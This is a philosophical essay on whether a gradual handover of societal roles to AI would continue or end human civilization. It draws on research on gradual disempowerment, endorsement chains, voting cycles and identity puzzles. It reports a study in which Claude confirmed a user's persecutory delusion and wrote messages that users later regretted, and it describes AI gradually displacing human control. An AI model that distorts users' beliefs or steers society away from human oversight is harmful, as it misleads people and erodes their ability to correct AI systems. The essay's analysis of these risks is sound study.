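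Gradualists take evidence from ordinary generations, in which humans replace humans, and apply it to a handover in which a society's members can stay but humans no longer fill its roles. Evidence that a society survives the first change is not evidence that it survives the second. A choir may outlive all its original singers, but we can't infer from this whether it would still be a choir if the singers stayed and a recording did the singing.

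A handover of roles turns into full succession simply because people die. The new members might be human children who never hold the old roles, or AI systems, if AI systems can be members at all. Gradualists who call the AI systems our descendants usually have AI members in mind. A slow handover is just as compatible with the new members being human children, which would leave a human population living in a society that other beings run.

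A gradualist can reply that machines have taken over human roles before, as power looms did with weaving. Kulveit and colleagues accept this, but point out that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people free to take up more complex work. Past transfers of roles to machines therefore all left humans with other work that their societies needed.

Roles have also passed from one group of people to another. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting from a strong position. England survived this change, which supports the gradualist. But the aristocrats also survived it, and many stayed rich, yet their presence and wealth were not enough to keep them in power.

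### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues explain why transferring a role away from humans could do damage that replacing the person in it does not. People influence institutions through deliberate controls such as voting, but they also do so without trying, because an institution that needs their work and cooperation has a reason to keep them reasonably well and willing. This influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

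When a tax clerk retires and a younger person takes the job, the state needs the new clerk as much as it needed the old one, so the bargaining power that comes with being needed passes from one generation to the next. If an AI system takes the job instead, no person inherits that power.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work and spending, and the rest from AI companies. A tax strike by half the population, evenly spread across incomes, would cost it 40% of its revenue. Years later, people provide only 10% of the revenue, so the same strike would cost the government 5%, even though the country has the same number of citizens and voters as before.

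Kulveit and colleagues note that consumers account for about 70% of US spending, and that about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. A person can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. If AI did most of the work, money would no longer flow mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to produce what people want. A company that kept humans in charge on principle would risk losing to competitors that did not.

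In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones. People who judged the process by their pay could therefore be reassured when it was easiest to change course. They might also remain rich in absolute terms while losing influence over what the economy produced. In a worse case, AI companies would bid up the price of land and energy until people could not afford necessities.

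States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this need encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. It also limited what governments could do, since police officers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Automated police would have no such ties. The closest existing parallel is a rentier state, which lives largely on income such as oil revenue. It depends less on its citizens, so it can more easily ignore what they want.

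Norway is a partial counterexample. It was a well-established democracy when it discovered its major oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. Good institutions can evidently survive when a state comes to depend less on taxing people's work. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, courts and army, so its experience does not show what would happen if a state did not need its citizens for anything.

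Culture has depended on people because ideas and customs could spread only through them. A custom that ruined the communities practicing it tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens once AI systems can create and pass on ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now take on the character with little prompting. The harm was small, but the character spread partly because models can easily reproduce it.

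Human culture could flourish and still lose its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but whose cultures are marginal within modern states. So even if AI systems faithfully preserved human customs, people might have little say in how the wider culture developed.

Trying to protect people in one area may leave them vulnerable in another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income so that people could keep buying what they want. But they would then rely for their income on a state that no longer needed them, and the companies could use their profits to lobby against the tax.

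A weakness of this explanation is that institutions look after people for reasons other than need. Most rich societies support people who will never work again, partly because those people have votes and relatives, and partly because other citizens think it is right. Kulveit and colleagues offer historical parallels for the importance of need, but they do not estimate how much of our institutions' good behaviour it explains. If conviction and law explain most of it, people could lose their economic usefulness without losing much else. However, the people who now hold those convictions also staff the institutions, and after a full handover they no longer would.

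### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios leave out the people who would fight back. He criticizes Kulveit and colleagues, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who gives a similar account, for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He says both accounts include feedback loops that make matters worse but none that would slow the process.

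Jedlička has plenty of historical examples of opposition to draw on. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Today unions bargain and strike over AI, and the workers it threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than weavers were. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union protects labour more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls companies' use of AI more tightly, so roles may move at different speeds and in different directions.

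If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička argues that a widespread belief that AI is about to transform everything could similarly provoke a political upheaval before AI is capable of transforming everything. He calls this a social singularity, meaning a break in social life that people bring about because they expect a technological one. The upheaval could stop the technology they expected.

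Kulveit and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism in 2025. They argue that people might not manage to notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, governments could use AI to predict and suppress protests, and countries that held back could fall behind their rivals. They also don't treat the outcome as inevitable, since they propose limits on AI's influence and faster, more representative forms of democracy. But Jedlička is right that they say little about open conflict, and his examples make a smooth transition less believable.

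The disagreement is largely about timing. A strike works when an employer needs the strikers. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, when the studios still needed their scripts. If machines had already been able to write acceptable ones, the strike would have cost the studios much less. The same methods could therefore stop a handover early on but fail later. Jedlička concedes that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the order it was meant to overturn, and that events might follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

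Some people would also side with AI systems. Jedlička describes a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds with robots within days, even though the robots could not speak. He expects that people who love AI systems, or earn their living from them, could become a political bloc of "AI-loyalists".

Jedlička's argument is about what is likely, so it doesn't refute the gradualist's premise that a handover *could* be gradual. But it weakens the comparison with ordinary generations, because children take over from their parents without anyone organizing to prevent it. If Jedlička is right, a handover to AI would probably involve a struggle over whether it should happen at all.

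### Two kinds of successionism

Successionists may be making either of two claims about AI replacing humanity. Control successionism concerns roles, and is the view that humans should no longer steer the future. Experiential successionism concerns which members matter. On this view, humans need no longer be the beings whose experiences give the world its value, and a universe containing only AI minds could be as good as ours or better.

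Control successionism comes in mild and strong forms. Someone with a mild view might think that AI systems that nobody could bribe would make better administrators than human officials. People with a stronger view think that humans should not choose the direction of their society, or even of their own lives, because AI systems would choose better.

A person can accept control successionism but reject experiential successionism by hoping for a world of happy humans governed by wise AI. The reverse position is harder to hold because if AI minds eventually replaced all humans, no humans would be left in control, although humans might have chosen that outcome while they were still in charge.

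The two views also depend on different evidence. If AI systems have no experiences, experiential successionism fails, because things could not go well for anyone in a universe without experience. Control successionism could still be true, since an unconscious system might govern competently. Chalmers's argument that a silicon brain could have experience is not a reason to put silicon brains in charge. A gradualist who moves from "AI systems could run our institutions" to "AI systems could take our place" has switched from the control view to the experiential one and needs a further argument.

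### Doing a task and holding authority

A court clerk may draft an order, but it binds nobody until a judge signs it. The clerk does the task, while the judge holds the authority, which means that others have to accept her decision and can hold her responsible for it. If an AI system drafted every order, it would take over the clerk's task, but the judge would keep her authority, at least formally.

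The value of that authority depends on how she uses it. A judge who signs 200 AI-drafted orders in an eight-hour day has an average of 2.4 minutes for each. Kulveit and colleagues imagine politicians in a similar position, who still officially make the decisions but rely on AI systems to advise them on what to pass, write the legislation, and explain existing law.

Control can also shift while a person continues to do the task. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes people who repeatedly asked the chatbot Claude what to say to a romantic interest and accepted its wording with little or no change. Claude also told them how long to wait before replying. They sent the messages themselves but had handed over most of the judgment involved, so a count of automated tasks would not include these cases.

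Formal authority can outlast real control by generations. The last Merovingian kings of the Franks kept the crown while officials known as mayors of the palace ran the kingdom. In 751 one of these officials, Pepin the Short, deposed King Childeric III with the pope's approval and took the crown himself, but by then the Merovingians had already lost most of their power. Similarly, a society that waited for AI systems to receive official titles before asking who was in charge could fail to notice that it had already lost control.

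### How much has moved so far

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The figure measures who led the work, rather than just how many lines of code Claude wrote. But humans supervised the work, so the figure does not mean that Claude held a quarter of the authority over Anthropic's research. Anthropic also used its own models to rate who led the work, and an AI developer is not a typical workplace.

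The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. Both percentages come from the same Census Bureau question. They measure how many firms use AI, regardless of how much it does, so a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements counts the same as a bank that lets AI systems approve its loans.

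Sharma and colleagues studied disempowerment in individuals, using AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a driver who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered.

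The researchers could rarely tell a person's true values from a transcript, so they mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. The most common severe form was the potential to distort someone's beliefs, for instance when Claude confirmed a user's delusion that people were persecuting them. This severe form appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

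Signs of actual harm were less common. About 0.048% of conversations showed that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018% that a user had acted against their own values. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so. The classifications are also approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels.

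In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and the kind of person who submits ratings may have changed. Users also gave conversations with such potential a thumbs-up more often than average. If people like handing over their judgment, companies that train models to please them may encourage it without intending to.

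Sharma and colleagues studied personal choices, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with people's influence over economies and states. A country might be full of clear-headed people who act on their own values but cannot change what their government does. Researchers could not detect this problem from low rates of disempowerment in chatbot conversations.

None of these figures measures authority directly, but researchers could try to. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and how much money they spend without supervision. Courts and ministries could also test their own oversight by putting deliberate errors into AI-drafted documents and counting how many the responsible official catches. A judge who signs nearly every draft may do so because the drafts are good, but if she also signs the ones with planted errors,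 she is no longer really making the decisions.

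## Endorsement at every step and objection at the end

A judge who carefully read every AI-drafted order would still be approving orders one at a time. A gradualist can appeal to the same step-by-step approval to defend a whole handover. If every generation approved of the next stage, then nobody forced a new society on anyone, and it may seem odd to object to the result.

### Chimps, humans and llamas

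Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher who opposes replacing humanity with AI, proposes a condition of this kind in *Why I am not a successionist*. She prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, but she doesn't claim that only biological beings have value. She would not have her family sterilized to make room for smarter and kinder people. But she would accept an extremely gradual improvement of humans if each generation produced and endorsed the next and nobody was being "replaced" at any particular instant.

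She compares this to our evolution from chimps (strictly, from an ancestor we share with them). In her contrasting case, chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps, and take over the planet.

Descent seems to explain the contrast between the two cases better than approval does. The llamas are not the chimps' offspring, and Panickssery does not say whether the chimps approved of anything. But even if the chimps had chosen to breed cleverer llamas, then let the llamas guard the food, and finally agreed to stop having young, many people would still say that llamas had replaced chimps. And there was hardly any endorsement in the case Panickssery accepts. At most, parents were fond of their young; none of our ancestors considered where their species was heading and approved of it.

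Approval cannot determine whether something persists, either. A restaurant's owner may gladly sell the premises to a shoe shop, but the restaurant still no longer exists. Approval might make a handover legitimate, in the sense that nobody imposed it on the people who lived through it. That would matter a great deal even if the handover ended our civilization.

### Why approval does not add up

An endorsement chain is a series of stages in which each approves of the next. For example, AI systems might control 10% of important decisions in a society where each generation will accept up to 10 percentage points more than it inherited. The first generation accepts 20%, the second 30%, and after nine steps AI systems control 100%. Every generation agreed to its own step, but the first would have objected to anything above 20%.

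Unlike identity, approval is not transitive. The first generation's approval of 20% does not commit it to approving whatever the second generation later approves, just as liking your friends does not commit you to liking theirs. Each generation has a sharp but different limit, so the example, unlike the sorites argument, does not depend on a vague word.

The first objection also comes long before the end. If people live to see what their children decide, the first generation will protest when the second accepts 30%. By the fourth or fifth step, the first generation will be dead, and the protesters will be people who had stopped at 30% or 40%. A government that polled only the generation in charge would find approval at every stage and might dismiss the protests as the usual complaints of old people.

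The problem may remain even when one person judges every step. Panickssery asks whether she would edit her own genes, one at a time, until she had become her own remote descendant. She is uncertain but thinks she might, if she could seriously reflect on each step and endorse it. A puzzle about a single person suggests that endorsing each step is too weak a safeguard.

### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), the philosopher Warren Quinn describes a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may either stay at his current setting or advance by one and receive $10,000, but he may never go back.

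Each week he has a clear reason to advance, since he gains $10,000 and feels no worse. If he always does so, he will end up with $10 million and in such pain that he would gladly give up the money to return to 0. His preferences therefore form a loop, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) sets out in this way, with each setting less attractive to him than the one on its right:

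0 < 1 < 2 < … < 999 < 1,000 < 0

At the start of every week he can try all the settings and compare them before the dial returns to where it was, so he cannot blame ignorance. He is one man with unchanging preferences, and he knows exactly how setting 1,000 feels. No generation in a handover to AI would be nearly so well informed.

Standard theories of rational choice imply that the self-torturer is irrational because his preferences are not transitive. A traditional argument that such preferences are irrational is that a trader could exploit anyone who has them. In the encyclopedia's example, Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. After three trades, Alex has the original computer and three dollars less. But it is hard to say which of the self-torturer's preferences is mistaken. Most people would accept a large sum for a pain they could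 not feel, and most would refuse any sum for a life of agony.

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy try to find the mistake with a proposal that Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. During a trial period, the self-torturer experiences each setting many times, in varying order, and describes how it feels. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. This difference is evidence that the second setting hurts slightly more, even if he cannot tell them apart on any one occasion. A rational person would count that extra pain, and at some point it would outweigh the money.

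Tenenbaum and Raffman have several replies, and the most relevant one here concerns risk. If each cigarette carries the same small chance of starting a cancer, then the smoker's hundredth choice is just like the first, and no tipping point ever arrives. A handover could work this way too. If each of 100 steps carried an independent 1% chance that people would lose control for good, the chance of losing it somewhere along the way would be

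1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Yet a generation considering the 90th step would face the same 1% as the generation that took the first.

### Projects with no decisive moment

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution starts from ordinary activities such as writing a book. They call this a vague project, because it has no definite moment of completion and no single minute of work is necessary. The writer could always read one more newspaper article and still finish. But if she stopped writing whenever she preferred to do something else, she would never finish the book.

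They conclude that in such a project the writer must do enough work overall. At any particular moment she is permitted but not required to work, even if she would rather not and that moment's work will make no difference. If she never finishes, her conduct as a whole was irrational, although no single decision was. They call this "top-down irrationality".

The self-torturer has two vague projects, to make enough money and to live more or less without pain. He may stop at a setting even though the next would feel the same, and he is rational if he ends up with an acceptable combination of money and pain. No single setting is the correct place to stop. If somebody offered him only a single step, however, he should take the money.

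Some philosophers reply that vague projects only produce sorites paradoxes, and so give no reason to revise the theory of rational choice. Even so, the solution gives a sensible answer to people who argue for the next step in a handover by saying it will do no harm. If people have the project of continuing to govern their own society, and the step belongs to a series that would end that project, they may refuse it without proving that it is harmful.

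No generation has to be the one that refuses. Tenenbaum and Raffman contrast vague projects with buying milk on a route home that passes seven shops, where someone who has walked past six must stop at the seventh. A gradual handover has no such last chance to stop, so every generation can reasonably leave the refusal to its children.

Forgetting makes this worse. In a variant of the puzzle, the self-torturer has amnesia, so he thinks an accident caused his pain and each week believes the offer is a one-off. He seems reasonable throughout but still ends up in agony. A generation that knew nothing of the earlier steps and expected no later ones would be in the same position, and nobody could fairly accuse it of a mistake.

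It is also doubtful that a succession of generations is enough like one person to have a project. According to the encyclopedia, an agent who changes so much that no lasting concerns remain may be unable to avoid choosing inconsistently over time. Societies can keep concerns alive through means such as constitutions and schools, but if these fail, there may be no one left for whom the whole series was irrational.

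The philosopher Michael Bratman advises the self-torturer to choose a stopping point in advance, say setting 25, and keep to it. Otherwise he can expect to go all the way to the last setting and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that if he goes on to 26 and stops there, he is richer and in no noticeable extra pain, so it's hard to see what he did wrong. They say a rational person has good reason to expect to stop in time.

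This objection is much weaker for a society, because people alive now do not control what later generations do. They have more reason than the self-torturer to set a limit early and make it hard to change, even though the limit will look arbitrary to the people who reach it.

### Majorities that vote for what nobody wants

Societies usually make such decisions by voting, which can fail in another way, even if the same people vote every time, remember everything, and have consistent preferences. Take a town with three voters and four possible arrangements for its courts:

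- *a*: human judges
- *b*: human judges who sign rulings drafted by AI
- *c*: AI rulings, with a right of appeal to a human
- *d*: AI rulings with no appeal

| Voter | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | *b* | *a* | *d* | *c* |
| Ben | *c* | *b* | *a* | *d* |
| Cleo | *a* | *d* | *c* | *b* |

Ann likes judges to have help but resents paying for appeals. Ben wants speed with a safeguard. Cleo wants human judges or, failing that, no pretence of human involvement. The town starts at *a*. Ann and Ben vote to move to *b*, Ben and Cleo to move from *b* to *c*, and Ann and Cleo to move from *c* to *d*. A majority has approved every reform, but all three voters prefer *a*, where they started, to *d*.

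If the town held one more vote, between *d* and *a*, it would vote unanimously to restore the human judges. The bad result therefore lasts only if nobody puts the original arrangement back on the ballot. But *b* would still beat *a*, so the town could repeat the cycle and pay for four more changes, much as Alex paid for his computers.

McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that such cycles are to be expected when options vary along several dimensions, such as cost, speed and rights of appeal. A group can get from almost any option to almost any other through a series of moves that a majority approves at each step. The proof requires only that people's preferences are continuous and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. Whoever chooses the order of the votes can therefore generally steer a group to almost any outcome,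 including one that everyone likes less than some alternative.

McKelvey also inferred that the existence of such a path is useless for choosing between outcomes. If a chain of majority votes leads from human government to AI government, another probably leads back, and others lead to arrangements that nobody has thought of. An endorsement chain made of majority votes is therefore little reason to favor the outcome it leads to.

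Feld, Grofman and Miller show in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to steer a series of votes towards the centre of the voters' opinions than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the centre. Ann, Ben and Cleo's town might therefore be atypical. But their result applies to voters whose opinions don't change. A handover could last for generations, and the centre would move as the voters changed.

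### What each generation takes as normal

In *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995), the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described one way standards move. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its careers as normal and measures losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk, and the smaller stocks become its baseline. A species can thus dwindle almost to nothing without any generation recording the full decline. Pauly's short essay offers anecdotes and no measurements.

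Frances Moore and colleagues measured something similar in *Rapidly Declining Remarkability of Temperature Anomalies May Obscure Public Perception of Climate Change* (2019). They used more than two billion Twitter posts to see when people in the United States remarked on the weather. Unusual temperatures prompted comment at first, but less as they recurred. People seemed to base their idea of normal weather on what they had experienced roughly two to eight years earlier. That is much shorter than a generation, so someone who lived through the start of a handover might be a poor witness to how things used to be.

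People mentioned the heat less, but the emotional tone of their posts showed that it still put them in a worse mood. Remarks about the weather are very different from judgments about who should govern, and Twitter users are not representative of the public. Even so, the finding is a reason not to treat silence as endorsement, since people may still mind having AI officials long after they stop complaining about them.

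How a change is displayed also affects whether people notice it. In *Binary Climate Data Visuals Amplify Perceived Impact of Climate Change* (2025), Grace Liu and colleagues showed some people a gradual rise in a town's winter temperatures and showed others whether its lake had frozen each winter. Those who saw the yes-or-no record thought climate change had affected the town more, although the warming was the same. A government could similarly report that the AI-drafted share of court orders had risen from 61% to 63%, or that for the third year running no judge had written an order alone. Both reports would be true, but the same public might respond differently to each. The starker report isn't necessarily fairer, since it can make a steady trend look like a sudden break.

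A small change to the earlier example shows how much a remembered baseline could matter. Let each generation accept 10 points more than a reference level, which gives weight *w* to the original 10% and the remaining weight to the level *x* that the generation inherited. The next level is then

x′ = 10w + (1 − w)x + 10

If *w* is 0, this is the original chain, which reaches 100% in nine steps. If *w* is 0.25, AI control rises to 20%, 27.5% and about 33%, and never passes 50%. In general the limit is 10 + 10/*w*, so any weight above one-ninth stops the chain short of complete AI control. Giving the starting point a modest weight is therefore enough to restrain a generation, but later generations may well ask why they should give it any.

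### Whether ancestors deserve a veto

Many people in the past would have rejected the abolition of slavery. If each generation had needed its ancestors' approval, slavery might still be legal, and few people today regret that the slaveholders were overruled. If this argument is right, the fact that the first generation would have hated an AI society is not an objection to that society.

The point applies more widely if, as Hanson claims, human values will keep changing even without AI. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reads Hanson as saying that past changes came mostly from competition, chance, and economic and technological change rather than careful thought. Philosophers and AI researchers call this value drift. Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks did not try to replace us with people more like themselves.

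Carlsmith answers that our gladness proves very little. Almost anyone would be glad that the process that created them did not create someone with different values instead. If we accidentally produced beings who wanted to maximize suffering, they too would be glad that we had not interfered. Whoever comes last would therefore approve of nearly any outcome.

A commenter on Panickssery's post describes a milder case from his own life. Between 2010 and 2025 he went through changes that his younger self would have been horrified by and fought for months. He now endorses them completely, and he expects more changes that would horrify him today. Most people would trust his later judgment, partly because he remembers both positions and can explain what changed his mind. A distant successor might not remember the earlier position or be able to explain why it was abandoned.

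Carlsmith suggests asking whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they had not made our values more like theirs. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps we could convince him that no one is by nature another person's property. If so, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. What he would think after hearing the arguments counts for a good deal, even though his first reaction isn't decisive.

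Hanson cannot easily accept this answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with the change. Carlsmith points out that Hanson seems to think the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection, yet wants us to follow their example in leaving the future alone. Doing so would tend to produce a future that would horrify us on reflection. If people care about what happens, the prospect of such drift is a reason to influence the future. Carlsmith adds that Hanson may overestimate how horrified the Greeks would be on reflection.

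The example of slavery therefore supports gradualism less than it seems to. If abolition happened because people came to see that slavery was wrong, it shows that our ancestors were open to correction, and an AI society would likewise need reasons that could persuade us. If values only drifted, we have no grounds for expecting the next drift to turn out as well.

The ancestors also disagreed among themselves. Slaveholders objected to losing their power over other people, while enslaved people had every reason to want their freedom. A person who objects to a future in which humans have no say over their own lives is closer to the position of the enslaved than to that of the slaveholder. But if AI systems turned out to have interests of their own, humans who refused ever to share power with them could be closer to the position of the slaveholder.

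Carlsmith wants to leave room for moral progress that living people would endorse on reflection, so he does not want them to fix today's values forever. He also admits he is somewhat uneasy about steering the values of those who come later. He compares it to diverting a rolling boulder from a button that would create one person to a button that would create someone else. This does not brainwash anyone, because neither person exists yet, but we may still wonder what right we have to touch the boulder. With AI systems, however, somebody has to decide how to train them, so people cannot avoid influencing their values by leaving events alone.

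### When a chain of approval would count

Panickssery asks for serious reflection on each step. This cannot be enough, because the self-torturer already does it with nearly perfect information about how every setting feels. People would also need to consider the whole series: where it began, how far it has gone, and where it will probably lead if they keep choosing the same way. Regular surveys could help, since they might detect small changes in how people describe their lives, as Arntzenius and McCarthy's records would for pain. But the first generation could not learn from any survey what the ninth stage would be like, so its approval can cover only the stages it understands.

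Freedom from manipulation is hard to secure. McKelvey's result means that someone could control the outcome by choosing the order of the questions, without deceiving anyone. If AI systems drafted a legislature's options, they would have some of this power whether or not anyone intended it. Even without manipulation, people may approve for reasons that aren't good ones. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people may welcome their successors because the idea relieves their distress.

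Some AI researchers hope to avoid such problems by appealing to what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, an idea known as coherent extrapolated volition. A commenter on *Why I am not a successionist* doubts that this is safe, because the result may depend heavily on the opinions people start with, which gives everyone a motive to influence those opinions beforehand. Aristotle's imagined change of heart has the same weakness, because our own opinions shape how we imagine it.

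Approval means more when people can withdraw it. Quinn's device can't be turned back down, which is a large part of why accepting each increase is so dangerous. But the right to undo the latest step would hardly help a man at setting 800, who would feel no better at 799. He needs to be able to go back a long way, just as Ann, Ben and Cleo need a vote on restoring their original courts, not only on reversing the last reform.

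A legal right to return may also be worthless without people who can use it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes institutions that treat human judgment as a slow and expensive bottleneck. Each time an institution bypasses it, people lose some of the skill and standing they need to challenge the AI systems, so the next delegation looks even more reasonable. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as procedures for contesting AI decisions.

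Those figures follow from Sahoo's assumptions and are not evidence about any real government. The mechanism is still plausible, and it undermines endorsement from within, because each decision to delegate could be sensible given the skills that remained. Sahoo proposes requiring human deliberation on some important decisions even when it is less efficient, and allowing only a supermajority to change budgets for long-term problems. Like the self-torturer's decision to stop at setting 25, such rules could be worth having even though they would look wasteful at almost every moment.

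The most demanding condition is that the system under judgment should not have shaped the people who judge it. Nobody could meet this condition literally, because every society raises the children who will later decide whether to keep it, and we don't dismiss support for democracy just because schools teach it. But growing up in a society differs in degree from being designed by it. A developer could train an AI system to approve of AI government, and its approval would then be evidence about the training. As AI systems took over more of a society's teaching, advising and voting, more of the endorsers would be designed systems or people who had learned from them.

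A weaker version is feasible. AI systems could have no part in choosing or training those who decide whether to extend the systems' powers, just as a company may not pick a friend to audit its accounts. Sahoo also suggests that different regions and generations keep separate forums for discussing their values. Some communities might go further and raise their children with much less AI. Those children would not be neutral either, and they might reject AI institutions only because they found them strange. But if they visited an AI-run city as adults, stayed long enough to understand it, and approved of it for the same reasons as its lifelong residents, their approval would be better evidence than that of another generation raised with AI institutions.

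## When displaced humans remain alongside AI successors

A community that had raised its children with little AI might still run its own schools and courts after AI systems had taken over everything else. Billions of other people could also still be alive, having lost only their positions. Ordinary generational turnover never leaves the replaced population alive. Nobody who was alive in 1900 is left to deny that we continue their civilization, but humans displaced by AI could deny that the AI systems continue theirs and claim that it still belongs to them.

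### Hobbes's second ship

Thomas Hobbes added a rival ship to Plutarch's story in *De Corpore* (1655), in a passage that Rose, Machery and colleagues (2020) quote in *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*. Hobbes supposes that someone keeps the old planks as the carpenters remove them and later puts them back together in the same order. If the repaired ship is the one that Theseus sailed, the reassembled ship seems to be that ship too, since it has the same planks in the same arrangement. But then the two ships would be numerically the same ship, which Hobbes calls absurd.

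While the old planks lie in a shed, many people accept that the repaired ship is the original. Once somebody assembles the planks into a second ship, the case for calling the repaired ship the original looks weaker, although the repaired ship hasn't changed.

Hobbes thought that whether a thing stays the same depends on what its name stands for. "Ship" stands for matter in a certain shape, so a ship with none of its old planks is a new ship. But a city remains the same as long as its acts come from the same institution, even if all its people are different. This helps the gradualist's case if AI systems take over an existing government, but it gives no clear answer if the displaced citizens also keep holding their own assembly under the old constitution.

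### The Sugababes

The history of the British pop group Sugababes is close to Hobbes's story. Siobhán Donaghy, Mutya Buena and Keisha Buchanan formed the group in 1998. Heidi Range replaced Donaghy in 2001, Amelle Berrabah replaced Buena in December 2005, and Jade Ewen replaced Buchanan in September 2009. Each change left two of the three singers in place, but after the third, no founder remained. The group re-recorded its next album, *Sweet 7*, to replace Buchanan's vocals with Ewen's.

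That line-up went on indefinite hiatus in 2011. The founders had reunited by 2012, but they did not own the name, so they performed as Mutya Keisha Siobhan. They regained the rights to "Sugababes" in 2019 and toured arenas under that name in 2025.

The later line-up had the name, the record contract and an unbroken history of small changes, while the founding trio had the original singers. Whoever owned the name could print it on tickets, but owning it could not have made either trio the original group, because the founders were the same three singers before and after they got it back. The parallel with Hobbes is imperfect in one respect, because the two trios hardly overlapped, whereas humans and AI systems might live side by side for centuries.

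### Nozick's closest continuer theory

The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a rule for such cases in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). He calls a later thing a continuer if it grows out of an earlier one and is a candidate for being the same thing. Under his rule, a continuer is identical with the earlier thing only if it is close enough to it and closer than any other continuer. If two continuers tie for closest, neither is the original. *closest continuer, closest predecessor and the quandary of overlap situations* (2010), a blog post, reproduces long extracts from the book.

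For a continuer to grow out of the original, the original must help cause it to be the way it is. Resemblance alone is not enough. Nozick imagines that as you die, molecules elsewhere in the universe happen to come together as an exact copy of your brain in a healthier body. The copy is not you, because nothing about you caused it to be the way it is. A society on a distant planet that happened to have our laws would fail the condition for the same reason. AI systems meet it if people built them and trained them on human writing.

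A continuer may also come after a gap. If a watchmaker takes a watch apart and reassembles it, the customer gets back the same watch she brought in, although for a while there was no watch. So the founders' years apart do not rule them out as the original Sugababes.

Nozick's best-known example is the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists whom the Nazis drove into exile. Suppose the Circle has 20 members and three of them reach Istanbul, where they keep meeting. In 1943 they hear that all the others are dead, and conclude that they are now the Vienna Circle. In 1945 they learn that nine others had reached America and had also kept meeting and pursuing the same philosophical programme. The American group is then the Vienna Circle in exile, and the Istanbul group turns out to have been an offshoot, although nothing about its three members has changed except what they know.

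The example simplifies real events. Of the Vienna Circle's 20 core members, 13 emigrated between 1931 and the start of the Second World War (University of Vienna, *The “Vienna Circle” („Wiener Kreis“)*). The philosopher Hans Reichenbach fled to Istanbul in 1933 and moved to Los Angeles in 1938 (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logical positivism*, 1998).

The theory leaves open whether to ask, at each step, which thing most closely continues the one just before it, or which most closely continues the original. These comparisons can give different answers because being the closest continuer is not transitive. The Sugababes of October 2009 shared two singers with the group of the previous month, but none with the group of 1998. Step-by-step comparison therefore tends to favour whatever a gradual process produces, which is what a gradualist wants, but a gradualist still has to justify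 choosing it.

Nozick also describes a mixed option, which follows the steps but goes back to an earlier stage if the sequence ends. Under that option, the Sugababes could have continued through Range, Berrabah and Ewen until 2011 and then resumed with the founders. Similarly, our civilization might continue through AI-run institutions and, if they collapsed after 200 years, resume when the surviving humans revived the old ones.

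### Humans and AI systems as rival continuers

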